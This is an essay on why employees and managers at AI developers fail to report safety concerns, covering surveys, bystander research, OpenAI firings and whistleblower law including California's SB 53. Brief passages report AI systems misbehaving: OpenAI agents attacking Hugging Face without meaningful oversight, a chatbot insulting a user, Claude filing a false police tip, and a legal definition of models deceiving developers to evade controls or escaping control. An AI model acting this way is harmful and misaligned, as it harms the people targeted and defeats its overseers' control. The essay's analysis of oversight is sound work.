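James Detert and Amy Edmondson found in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) that employees follow unspoken rules about when it is unsafe to speak up at work. These include not criticising anything the boss may have helped to create, not going over the boss's head, and not embarrassing the boss in front of others. People bring these rules from earlier jobs and from life outside work, so they may keep quiet even under a manager who has never punished anyone and would like to hear about the problem.

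The fear also has a basis in experience. Nearly half of those who reported misconduct told the Institute of Business Ethics and the Ethics & Compliance Initiative that they had suffered for it. These are the employees' own perceptions, and someone who misses a promotion may wrongly blame an earlier report or never learn that the report was the cause.

Ethisphere nevertheless found that 77% of employees believed their organisation would enforce its ban on retaliation, and 87% believed their own manager would follow it. But these averages include many people who have never had anything to report. Among those who witnessed something but stayed silent, 34% said the person they would have reported was senior. General trust in the company may not help much in those cases.

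Reporting also varies with rank. In HR Acuity's survey, 97% of executives who encountered misconduct reported it, compared with 63% of hourly workers. Gallup found a smaller gap, with 55% of leaders and managers reporting unethical behaviour, compared with 39% of other employees. Senior people may have less to fear, and they may also find it easier to get something done about a problem.

Fear alone does not explain why older employees report misconduct less often than younger ones. According to the Institute of Business Ethics, 70% of employees aged 18–34 reported the misconduct they knew about, compared with 54% of those aged 55 and over. Yet the younger reporters were more likely to suffer for it (52% compared with 33%). Older employees may choose more carefully which matters to report, or younger ones may not yet know the risks.

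### Loyalty to colleagues

Employees who feel safe reporting may still stay silent because they don't want a friend to lose their job. In the defence study, Sarbin thought this reluctance was too deep-seated for clearer rules to overcome. Surveys suggest it is a less important reason for silence. Only 13% of witnesses in Ethisphere's survey who stayed silent said they feared a report would harm their team, far fewer than cited fear of retaliation.

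For *The pull to do nothing would be strong*, Holden, Munro and colleagues (2025) interviewed people from 16 financial services organisations about what they would do if a coworker's behaviour suggested an insider threat. The participants were confused about how reporting worked. Some said both that they would report a coworker and that they would not.

Holden and colleagues concluded that employees want to report such behaviour, "but not at their own expense". This fits self-protection better than loyalty as a reason for silence, though the two are hard to separate because someone who reports a popular colleague hurts that colleague and may also lose the goodwill of the rest of the team. The interviews covered attitudes, and the researchers note that there is little evidence about how much people use these reporting systems or how well they work.

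Financial firms have dealt with regulators and compliance departments for decades. If their staff are still unsure how to report a coworker, staff at young AI developers are unlikely to find it easier. Beri and Baker add that the AI industry is fairly tight-knit, which could make the social consequences of reporting worse. A researcher who reports a colleague may have to work with that colleague's friends at the next company too.

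### The assumption that someone else has reported it

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested whether people are less likely to seek help in an emergency when they believe others are also aware of it. They put each student alone in a room to talk with other students over an intercom. One of the other students, actually a recorded voice, then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure was 62% among those who believed there was one other listener and 31% among those who believed there were four.

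The students could not see or hear how the others reacted. It was enough to believe that other people knew about the emergency and might be dealing with it. Darley and Latané called this "diffusion of responsibility".

A short calculation shows what it does to a group. Suppose there really are five listeners and each has an independent 31% chance of getting help. The chance that at least one does so is:

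1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵ ≈ 84%

This is almost the same as the 85% for a single listener, so the extra witnesses make almost no difference. By the same reasoning, a worrying test result seen by ten researchers may be no more likely to reach someone with authority than one seen by a single researcher.

The students in the experiment were strangers facing an emergency that lasted a few minutes, whereas employees have days to ask each other whether anyone has reported a problem. In a 2011 review of bystander experiments, Peter Fischer and colleagues found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. But companies often keep reports confidential, so other witnesses cannot tell whether a colleague has already reported the problem.

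Ethisphere's survey did not include this reason among its answer choices, so it cannot show how common the reason is. Philosophers call a similar difficulty "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one seems responsible for it. *Excuses, Excuses* applies the idea to the people who build AI systems, using earlier studies in which they discussed their moral responsibilities. They felt responsible for more than their own narrow role but lacked a strong professional community with which to test their choices. Staff who feel responsible may still wait for a colleague to raise a concern first.

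### Not knowing where to report

Many employees do not know what reporting channels they have. HR Acuity found that nearly all organisations offer anonymous reporting, but only 56% of employees know about it. Employees who knew were 1.8 times as likely to report anonymously. This difference is weak evidence that awareness changes behaviour, since people can hardly use a channel they have never heard of, and those who plan to report have a reason to look for one.

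Fear seems to keep more people silent than not knowing where to report does. Only 14% of the witnesses who stayed silent in Ethisphere's survey said they had not known whom to contact. Most people who reported something told their manager (60%), while 11% used a compliance helpline. The official channel matters most when the manager is involved in the problem or has already ignored it.

Asking how to report a concern can itself feel risky, because a colleague who hears the question may guess that there is something to report. An insider at an AI company told AIWI that they were not well informed about its whistleblowing procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly".

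### Doubt about one's own judgement

Employees often see something troubling without being sure that it matters. Of the witnesses in Ethisphere's data who stayed silent, 19% had doubted that the misconduct was significant enough to report, while only 0.3% said they were not concerned about it. Most of the doubters therefore seem to have been worried, and may have needed only someone they could ask.

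According to Gartner (2024), a consultancy, employees think many of the policy violations they see are harmless, and are 57% more likely to report one if they believe it hurts the company. They report only 55% of even the violations they consider significant. Another unspoken rule that Detert and Edmondson found is not to raise a problem without solid data or a solution, and staff who notice an irregularity rarely have either.

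People also judge a situation by how others react to it. In a second experiment, published in 1968, Latané and Darley let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in forms. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups. If each of the three had acted as a lone student would, the figure would have been about 98%. Each student saw that the other two looked calm and concluded that the smoke was probably harmless.

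This seems to closely fit the case of a model behaving strangely in front of a whole research team. A junior researcher may notice it first, see that more experienced colleagues are not worried, and assume that they understand the behavior. Those colleagues may be waiting for each other to react. They may also be right not to worry, since most odd results have dull explanations.

### Thirty people who did report

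Beri and Baker studied 30 famous whistleblowers who overcame these obstacles. For each case, they used interviews, press reports and some academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the employer, the wrongdoing and what followed. They looked for anything that might have discouraged the whistleblower, and marked the case as unclear when the sources did not settle the matter.

| Possible deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear |
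|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Legal trouble | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Harm to the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 |

At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers had moral reasons for reporting. At least ten also held a grudge, and eight had some financial motive. Whistleblowers have an interest in looking principled, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case before deciding on a motive. Their finding about moral motives agrees with an earlier study of people who reported pharmaceutical companies.

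The whistleblowers' fears were often justified. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and at least four received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of 43–57% but helped those of 17–30%. At least 90% understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, so the sample contains few people with only a vague suspicion.

The study cannot show why others stayed silent, because it includes only people who spoke. Suppose 100 frightened employees and 100 unafraid ones see the same wrongdoing, and 10 of the frightened employees and 40 of the unafraid ones report it. Only 20% of those who report it are frightened. A researcher who studied only those 50 people might think fear hardly mattered, even though it cut reporting among the frightened employees by three-quarters.

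Beri and Baker knew about this problem and tried to gather information on colleagues who had kept quiet, but it was too sparse and imprecise to publish. Publicity adds a further distortion, since most of the 30 did not seek anonymity and newspapers prefer stories about people they can identify. The 30 also include nobody who had a minor concern and told no one, or told one manager and dropped it.

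The whistleblowers reported internally before they reported externally, which suggests that silence is not always the first response. An employee may speak up once, get nowhere and then stop. In Gallup's survey, 9% of witnesses who stayed silent gave a bad experience with an earlier report as a reason.

### What staff at AI developers say

AIWI, a whistleblower support group, interviewed current and former insiders at leading AI companies. Many did not know, understand or trust their employer's internal reporting system, and suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI did form a reasonably good impression of at least one company's system. People who talk to such a group probably trust their employers less than most, so the interviews show that these attitudes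 exist but not how common they are.

AIWI and Coventry University have designed a survey that could provide better evidence of why staff stay silent. It is for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them, how they judge a concern and which channels they would use. Every question is optional, including the one about who their employer is. In June 2026 AIWI was still recruiting participants and had promised a report, but had not published results.

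The survey faces the same distrust it is meant to measure. AIWI promises not to collect metadata, but also says it checks metadata on how people complete the survey to catch impostors. An already nervous employee could reasonably wonder which is true. Respondents will also be volunteers, who may be unusually worried about safety.

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could readily name problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Many knew which safeguards they wanted but felt unable to introduce them. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, said they worked in organisations where raising concerns "costs you professionally". Deadlines, box-ticking and rewards for speed also made it harder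 to act on concerns.

These findings suggest that ignorance of the risks is not the main obstacle, which fits the research on futility and fear. But the problems the engineers named are familiar, and they had probably discussed them before. Recognising that a new model has just done something dangerous could be much harder. The study also covered a broad range of employers, and engineers at the leading AI developers may have more influence than most.

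### Shares and stock market listings

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers why employees might hide information from an outside reviewer who checks whether their company follows its safety framework. Employees may fear retaliation or think that speaking up would be futile. They may also want to protect their high pay or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. In addition, a record showing that the company knew of a danger and did too little could help prove negligence in court.

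Homewood and colleagues also cite an experiment in which groups behaved dishonestly when their members shared a reward. They argue that a rise in an AI company's market value could be such a reward. If an employee who owns shares files a safety report that delays a release, the report may cost them and their colleagues money, so self-interest and loyalty would both be reasons to stay silent.

Suppose an employee holds $2 million in company shares, and reporting a concern would delay a model and reduce the company's value by 1%. The employee would lose $20,000, and 1,000 colleagues with the same holding would lose $20 million between them. These figures are invented, but they show how a report about one test could cost people throughout the office money.

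Shares can also give staff a reason to speak. If the problem has a 5% chance of later halving the company's value, ignoring it costs shareholders 2.5% on average, which is more than the 1% they lose from the delay. An employee who plans to keep the shares should therefore want the problem fixed, although one who expects to sell soon has less reason to care because the buyer would bear the later loss. Shares may also discourage external reporting more than internal reporting, since a problem fixed quietly does less damage to the share price.

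Expected stock market listings make this more pressing. The New York Times reported in September 2026, in an article carried by The Irish Times, that Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to list their shares within a year. It is unknown whether these plans have made their staff quieter. Homewood and colleagues draw on research in other industries, and many employees at both companies have publicly criticised the pace of AI development despite having a lot of money at stake.

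### What staff do instead

Employees who do not report a concern may still talk about it. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another said that Coxon had taken the group chat public. A dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google described similar conversations in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

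Part of this discussion was internal reporting, since six interviewees said that AI workers were urging top executives to pause development. Most of it concerned the speed of the whole industry, which executives already knew about and often worried about themselves. It does not show that staff were hiding broken rules or strange test results from people who could have dealt with them.

A group chat can make a report more likely. Someone who doubts their judgement can find out that others are worried too, and several people who go to an executive together are harder to punish than one. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, said people had long avoided speaking publicly for fear of seeming alarmist. After Coxon resigned, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind voiced their fears under their own names.

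The same chat can also take the place of a report. Once 50 people have read about a skipped test, each may feel that the matter is known and that someone more senior will deal with it. If nobody in the chat has the authority to act, the company has not received a report.

Some staff have tried to organise more formally. That month, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people thinking of leaving to consider how they could use their leverage by staying. A coalition could reduce the risk to any one member, but someone inside the company would still have to tell it which commitment had been broken.

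## Why supervisors do not pass reports on

### The supervisor's position

Ethisphere found that employees who speak up usually tell their manager, and OpenAI lists the manager first among the people who can take a report of misconduct. What happens to a report therefore often depends on the manager.

Two days before a launch, a researcher may tell the manager of a team that tests models before release that one of last week's results looks wrong. The manager could rerun the test, leave the matter until after the launch, or tell the people who approve releases. Rerunning the test is often right, because the team knows its own tests best. But it also lets the manager put off the harder decision of whether to report the problem, and the launch may go ahead with the question still open.

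A manager has more to lose than the researcher who spots an error. The manager is responsible for the deadline and may have approved the faulty result. Spotting the error makes the researcher look careful, but the manager may seem negligent for passing it on.

Settling a concern informally can be good management. The supervisors in Wood and Marshall-Mies's focus groups preferred to deal with drinking or marital trouble themselves, and some of them may have helped. But senior staff hear nothing whether a manager settles a concern or drops it, so they cannot tell which happened. And if three teams each fix the same fault without reporting it, nobody learns that it keeps coming back.

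### The US defence study of supervisors

*Enhancing Supervisor Reporting of Behaviors of Concern* (PERSEREC, 2019) draws on earlier studies and expert interviews to examine what stops supervisors from reporting and what might help. People who threaten security or have personal problems may show early signs, but supervisors do not always recognise these signs or report them to the right office.

Dickerhoof and colleagues, who built on this work, list the observer's relationship with the wrongdoer as a barrier to reporting, along with the familiar barriers of doubt, group loyalty and dislike of informing. That relationship probably deters supervisors more than coworkers, since a supervisor may have to keep managing the person.

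The experts recommended clearer policy, more training with realistic scenarios and better relationships between supervisors and security managers, the officials who handle such reports. Better relationships seem especially useful when signs are doubtful, because a supervisor who knows the security manager can ask whether something is worth reporting before making a formal accusation. That is harder if the security manager has little time. Dickerhoof and colleagues suggested that the department consider making the role a main job everywhere instead of an extra duty.

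Some of the experts also thought the department did too little to hold people accountable for reporting, and that this might be one reason for the shortage of reports. The missing records that Dickerhoof and colleagues counted fit this view, although some supervisors may have told a security manager who never recorded the incident.

PERSEREC also assessed a set of British government tools for raising concerns about employees at risk, and judged them an excellent model for people in high-risk positions but unsuitable for use with all cleared staff. MITRE's *Supervisors as a Security Sensor* describes a similarly targeted approach, in which behavioural scientists interview at least 20 people in each role, along with their supervisors, and then set out the stresses and worrying behaviour a supervisor might see in that role. An AI developer could do this for staff who can copy a model's weights,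 the numbers that make up a trained model.

The experts' proposals are sensible, but interviews cannot show whether adopting them would lead to more reports. Training helps supervisors who do not recognise a warning sign, but it may do little for those who recognise one and would rather not pass it on.

### Experiments on passing on bad news

People are reluctant to deliver bad news even when they are not to blame for it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser showed this in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970). In their experiment, participants learned that someone else should phone home about either good or bad news. Participants gave that person a fuller message when the news was good. Rosen and Tesser called this the "MUM effect", for keeping mum about undesirable messages.

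Supervisors have some reason to be reluctant to pass reports on. In *Shooting the Messenger* (2019), Leslie John, Hayley Blunden and Heidi Liu reported 11 experiments in which people tended to dislike whoever brought them bad news, even if that person had no part in causing it.

Managers often have some responsibility for the problem, which makes them less likely to pass the report on. In three laboratory experiments on how people filter information in a hierarchy, Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts found that people who distrusted the recipient held more back, particularly information that reflected badly on themselves (*Information Filtration in Organizations*, 1974).

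Mark Keil, Ghi Paul Im and Magnus Mähring (2007) studied a situation closer to that at an AI developer in *Reporting Bad News on Software Projects*. They asked people in the United States and South Korea to imagine being responsible for a troubled software project. The Americans were more willing to report the trouble when they could shift the blame to someone else, but the researchers found no significant effect among the Koreans. Although nobody's job was at stake in this role play, the result suggests that some managers will report another team's mistake more readily than their own.

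### The arithmetic of a chain

A company can lose many reports even if each manager is fairly conscientious. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a concern has to go through three managers, and each passes on 80% of the concerns that deserve to go further. The share that gets through is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51%

Nearly half the concerns disappear, although no manager drops more than one in five of those received.

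Now suppose the company adds a second route, such as a hotline, which catches half of all concerns independently of the managers. A concern is lost only if both routes fail, so the share that gets through becomes:

1 − (0.488 × 0.5) = 0.756, or about 76%

To achieve this without the hotline, each manager would have to pass on about 91% of concerns.

The gain shrinks if both routes end with the same executives. Suppose the third person in the chain is an executive who acts on 80% of concerns and responds the same way whichever route they take. The two managers below deliver 64% of concerns to the executive. To catch half on its own, as before, the hotline has to deliver 62.5%, because the executive acts on only 80% of those. Together, the two routes then deliver 86.5% of concerns, and the executive acts on 80% of these, or 69% of all concerns. Adding more hotlines to the same executive could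 not raise the total above 80%.

The difference is larger for concerns the executive would rather not hear, such as those about the executive's own decisions. The second row of the table shows what happens if the executive acts on only half of these concerns.

| Share the executive acts on | Managers only | Second route to someone else | Second route to the same executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 76% | 69% |
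| 50% | 32% | 66% | 43% |

Real managers do not decide independently. A concern with strong evidence may convince all three, while a vague one may convince none. If they always agreed, 80% of concerns would get through the chain instead of 51%. Hotline staff might reject the same vague concerns, in which case the hotline would add less.

The calculation also assumes that managers pass on each concern in full or not at all. In practice, a manager may pass on a weaker version, as Rosen and Tesser's participants did. A failed safety test could reach the chief executive as "some open questions about testing".

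### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

The best-known case of safety information not reaching the top of an AI developer involves an early test of GPT-4. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release, with procedures dating from 2021. In 2022, Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

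Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. He said he had heard that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. By his account, the board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's public support forum that a Microsoft chatbot, Sydney, had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were authentic, but they resembled those that other users received after the new Bing came out in February 2023. It is unclear from the post which model produced the replies he reported.

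Microsoft disputed Kokotajlo's account in the same article. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board approved it.

Later accounts contradict the first part of this statement. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in May 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board evaluated it. Both sides could be right about the approval, since the board may have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before the 2023 release.

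OpenAI's board of directors, a separate body, learned of the test by chance. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* cites a Wall Street Journal report that an employee told an independent director about it after a board meeting. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had attended the meeting but had not mentioned the test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* also states that Altman did not tell the directors, but this adds little confirmation because both accounts go back to the journalist Keach Hagey.

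It is unclear which managers at either company knew about the test, or when. Someone may have thought it too minor to report to the directors, and Campbell testified that the model did not pose a huge risk. She objected because OpenAI needed to show, before the technology became more powerful, that people would reliably follow its safety process.

The directors could not easily find out for themselves. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later called the chief executive the board's "main conduit to the company", as Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reports. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that the board did not trust the information it received enough to make informed decisions. The employee who spoke up after the meeting gave the board a second source of information, but only because that person happened to talk to a director.

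The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle who knew about the test in India.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require of managers

Under OpenAI's January 2026 policy, managers are expected to listen, take concerns seriously and "promptly escalate issues through the appropriate reporting pathways". The policy sets no deadline for escalating, but OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally to update the reporter within 30 days.

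The policy also leaves managers room to keep a concern to themselves. OpenAI tells staff that whoever receives a misconduct report will pass it on if they cannot resolve it, so a manager who feels able to resolve it may see no need to tell anyone. For safety concerns, OpenAI relies on discussion within teams, and a manager can easily believe the discussion is continuing when the researcher who raised the concern thinks it has failed.

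Anthropic added a duty for managers to escalate when it revised its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It released the revision internally in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. The new version also adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation before they report it. Anthropic's reporting policy is narrower than OpenAI's, which covers everything from fraud to unsafe model behaviour, but a narrow duty may be easier for managers to apply.

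### Whether a duty to escalate can be enforced

A company can punish a manager for burying a concern only if it finds out. If a researcher mentions a problem in a corridor and the manager forgets it, there is no record, and the researcher may be the only other person who knows.

Suppose a manager who escalates a concern suffers 2 units of harm from delay and embarrassment, while one caught burying it suffers 10. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected harm from burying it is only 1, so a selfish manager stays quiet. That manager would be better off escalating once the chance of discovery exceeded 20%. Instead of making discovery more likely, the company could triple the penalty, but managers might then pass on every trivial doubt to protect themselves, or avoid conversations in which they might hear a concern.

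Better records would make a company more likely to discover that a manager had not passed a concern on. If employees put concerns in writing and managers had to respond by a fixed date, the company could check what had happened. It could also use Dickerhoof and colleagues' method of comparing known incidents with the concerns that managers had passed on. For events that plainly require a report, Dickerhoof and colleagues recommended sending the data straight to the security system, so that nobody has to decide whether to report them. A developer could do the same when a model goes into use without a required approval.

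The duty to pass reports on is harder to enforce in doubtful cases, since it would be unfair to punish a manager for misjudging a strange test result. A company could avoid this problem by requiring managers to pass on a report whenever an employee says they believe someone has broken the safety framework. A manager who disagrees could add a note saying so.

OpenAI may already have grounds to discipline a manager who does not pass on a report, since this could count as misconduct. But its policy specifically mentions discipline for retaliation and not for failing to escalate, so managers could reasonably read the duty to escalate as general advice.

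A duty to pass concerns on could help managers who already want to do so, even if the company rarely enforces it. They can tell the team, and the executive whose launch may be delayed, that the rules required the report. This makes it look less like a personal accusation.

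## Retaliation and the law that protects people who report

A rule that requires people to report gives them some protection when they do, but it doesn't stop an employer from retaliating. Retaliation means harming someone's job, pay, standing or prospects because they reported something. Employers rarely admit to it, so most cases are arguments about why a company dismissed someone. The best-known disputes at AI developers involve OpenAI, perhaps partly because the press follows the company closely.

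### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo left that April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He said he had given up his equity to stay free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

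After Vox reported on the agreements, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause, and that it embarrassed him. The company dropped the clause. Sayidali and colleagues credit the media coverage for this change and note that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

The clause applied to former employees, so it did not stop anyone from telling a manager about a problem. But it weakened the position of staff whose reports led to no action, because if they resigned in protest, they could not explain why without putting their equity at risk.

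In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They also wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in NBC Los Angeles, *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*).

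The signatories asked companies to give up such agreements and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. Companies have some reason to resist the last request, because an employee who loses an argument may sincerely believe that the process has failed.

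### Disputed dismissals

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had accused him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking information. The reporters could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked.

Aschenbrenner later said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak and had shared it with board members. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* discusses his claim that OpenAI told him it would have given him only a warning, rather than firing him, if he had not written the memo. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he described the alleged leak as a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not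 lead to his departure.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI punished him for the leak, but more severely because of the memo. But he is the only public source for the remark. Office politics may also have played a part, since he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had tried to remove Altman a few months earlier.

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her firing was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove that this was retaliation. An outsider would have about as much difficulty ruling it out.

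On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They had argued inside the company against new model designs that would make it harder for people to follow a model's reasoning. Balesni had discussed a proposal on the issue with a board member and a senior executive, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. In September, after The Information published details of a new model's design, OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Investigators suspected an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, of passing on secrets, and found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with him. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential.

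The three fired researchers say they never shared confidential information and never received a written explanation. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that was investigating an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation, and wrote that "talking to METR was my job", as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. Wang said OpenAI fired her for reading an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

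In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three safety researchers it fired had described. The company also said it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

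A company that finds its secrets in the press has good reason to investigate, and safety researchers who work with outsiders are obvious people to question. This also makes a leak inquiry a convenient pretext for retaliating against them. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were a response to leaks or retaliation. Whatever the reason, Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns.

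### Gaps in US law

Most US employees work "at will", which means an employer can dismiss them for any reason that the law does not forbid. A company's promise not to retaliate may add little protection. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), such a policy creates enforceable rights only if it expressly says so and the employment contract does not cancel them. An employee therefore usually needs a statute that covers what they reported, whom they told and what kind of worker they are.

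Many statutes cover only reports of illegal conduct. They may not protect an employee who thinks a model might help someone build a weapon, because even a grave danger can be legal. An early draft of the California report by Bommasani and colleagues seemed to favour protecting reports that a company has broken its own policies. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected that this would give companies a reason to adopt weaker policies, because each strict rule would give staff more to report. They preferred a test based on how serious and likely the danger is. Federal law already protects government employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

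Protection can also depend on who receives the report. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, protects people who report breaches of securities law. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), an executive said his company had fired him for complaining to senior management. The Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so it does not cover someone who tells only their employer.

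The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, protects employees who report internally, but mainly when they report fraud at listed companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, their staff would gain this protection. It would cover a warning about a dangerous model only if the warning also concerned something like misleading investors.

Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, identify further gaps that matter especially at AI developers:

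- Safety researchers raise problems as part of their job, and in some states an employer can argue that doing one's job is not whistleblowing.
- Many employees are not US citizens and may lose their visa along with their job.
- Statutes do not expressly mention equity, which makes up roughly half of an engineer's pay at Anthropic on self-reported figures, although courts may still award it.

### The claim about internal reporters

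AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues as showing that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. It adds that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. But the 90% figure is a share of cases, so it doesn't measure how likely an internal reporter is to suffer retaliation.

Suppose 10,000 people report internally and 2% of them bring a retaliation case, while 400 report externally and 5% of them do. That makes 200 internal cases and 20 external ones. Internal reporters bring 91% of the cases, even though each external reporter is two and a half times as likely to bring one.

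If internal reporters bring 90% of retaliation cases, there are nine internal cases for every external one. This would indicate a higher risk for internal reporters only if they outnumbered external reporters by less than nine to one. The ratio may well be higher, since most people who report anything tell their manager. Court cases also leave out people who suffer quietly, settle early or have no law to sue under. In addition, many whistleblowers report both internally and externally.

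Retaliation is still a serious risk. Nearly half of the people who had reported concerns in two of the surveys described earlier said they had suffered for it, as did more than half of the famous whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied. The 90% figure cannot show whether reporting externally would have been safer.

### California's SB 53

Two California laws fill some of the gaps. The older one, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers every industry. It protects employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, either to a government agency or within the company. An employee who reported only to a manager could therefore sue under section 1102.5, even though Dodd-Frank would not protect them. But the employee must have reasonably believed that the conduct was illegal.

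SB 53, California's frontier AI law, has applied since January 2026 and also protects people who report some dangers that don't involve a breach of the law. This extra protection covers only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

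The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that it is unclear who belongs to this group. A researcher who tests models for biological risks surely does, but an engineer who works on training speed and happens to notice a disabled safeguard may not.

The danger must be specific and substantial, and must result from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

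Many problems that staff notice would not meet this threshold. Grok's production of child sexual abuse material was a grave harm but not one of the listed forms, and Claude's false tip to the police did not threaten 50 lives. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder case. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over about two and a half days, so it was a cyberattack without meaningful oversight. But to be protected, a covered employee who had warned of it beforehand would have needed reasonable cause to believe that such an attack could do $1 billion in damage.

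All employees, including those outside the covered group, are protected when they report a breach of SB 53 itself. The law requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, so skipping a safety test can breach California law if the framework required the test. At OpenAI, this may depend on whether the requirement was in the Frontier Governance Framework or only in the Preparedness Framework.

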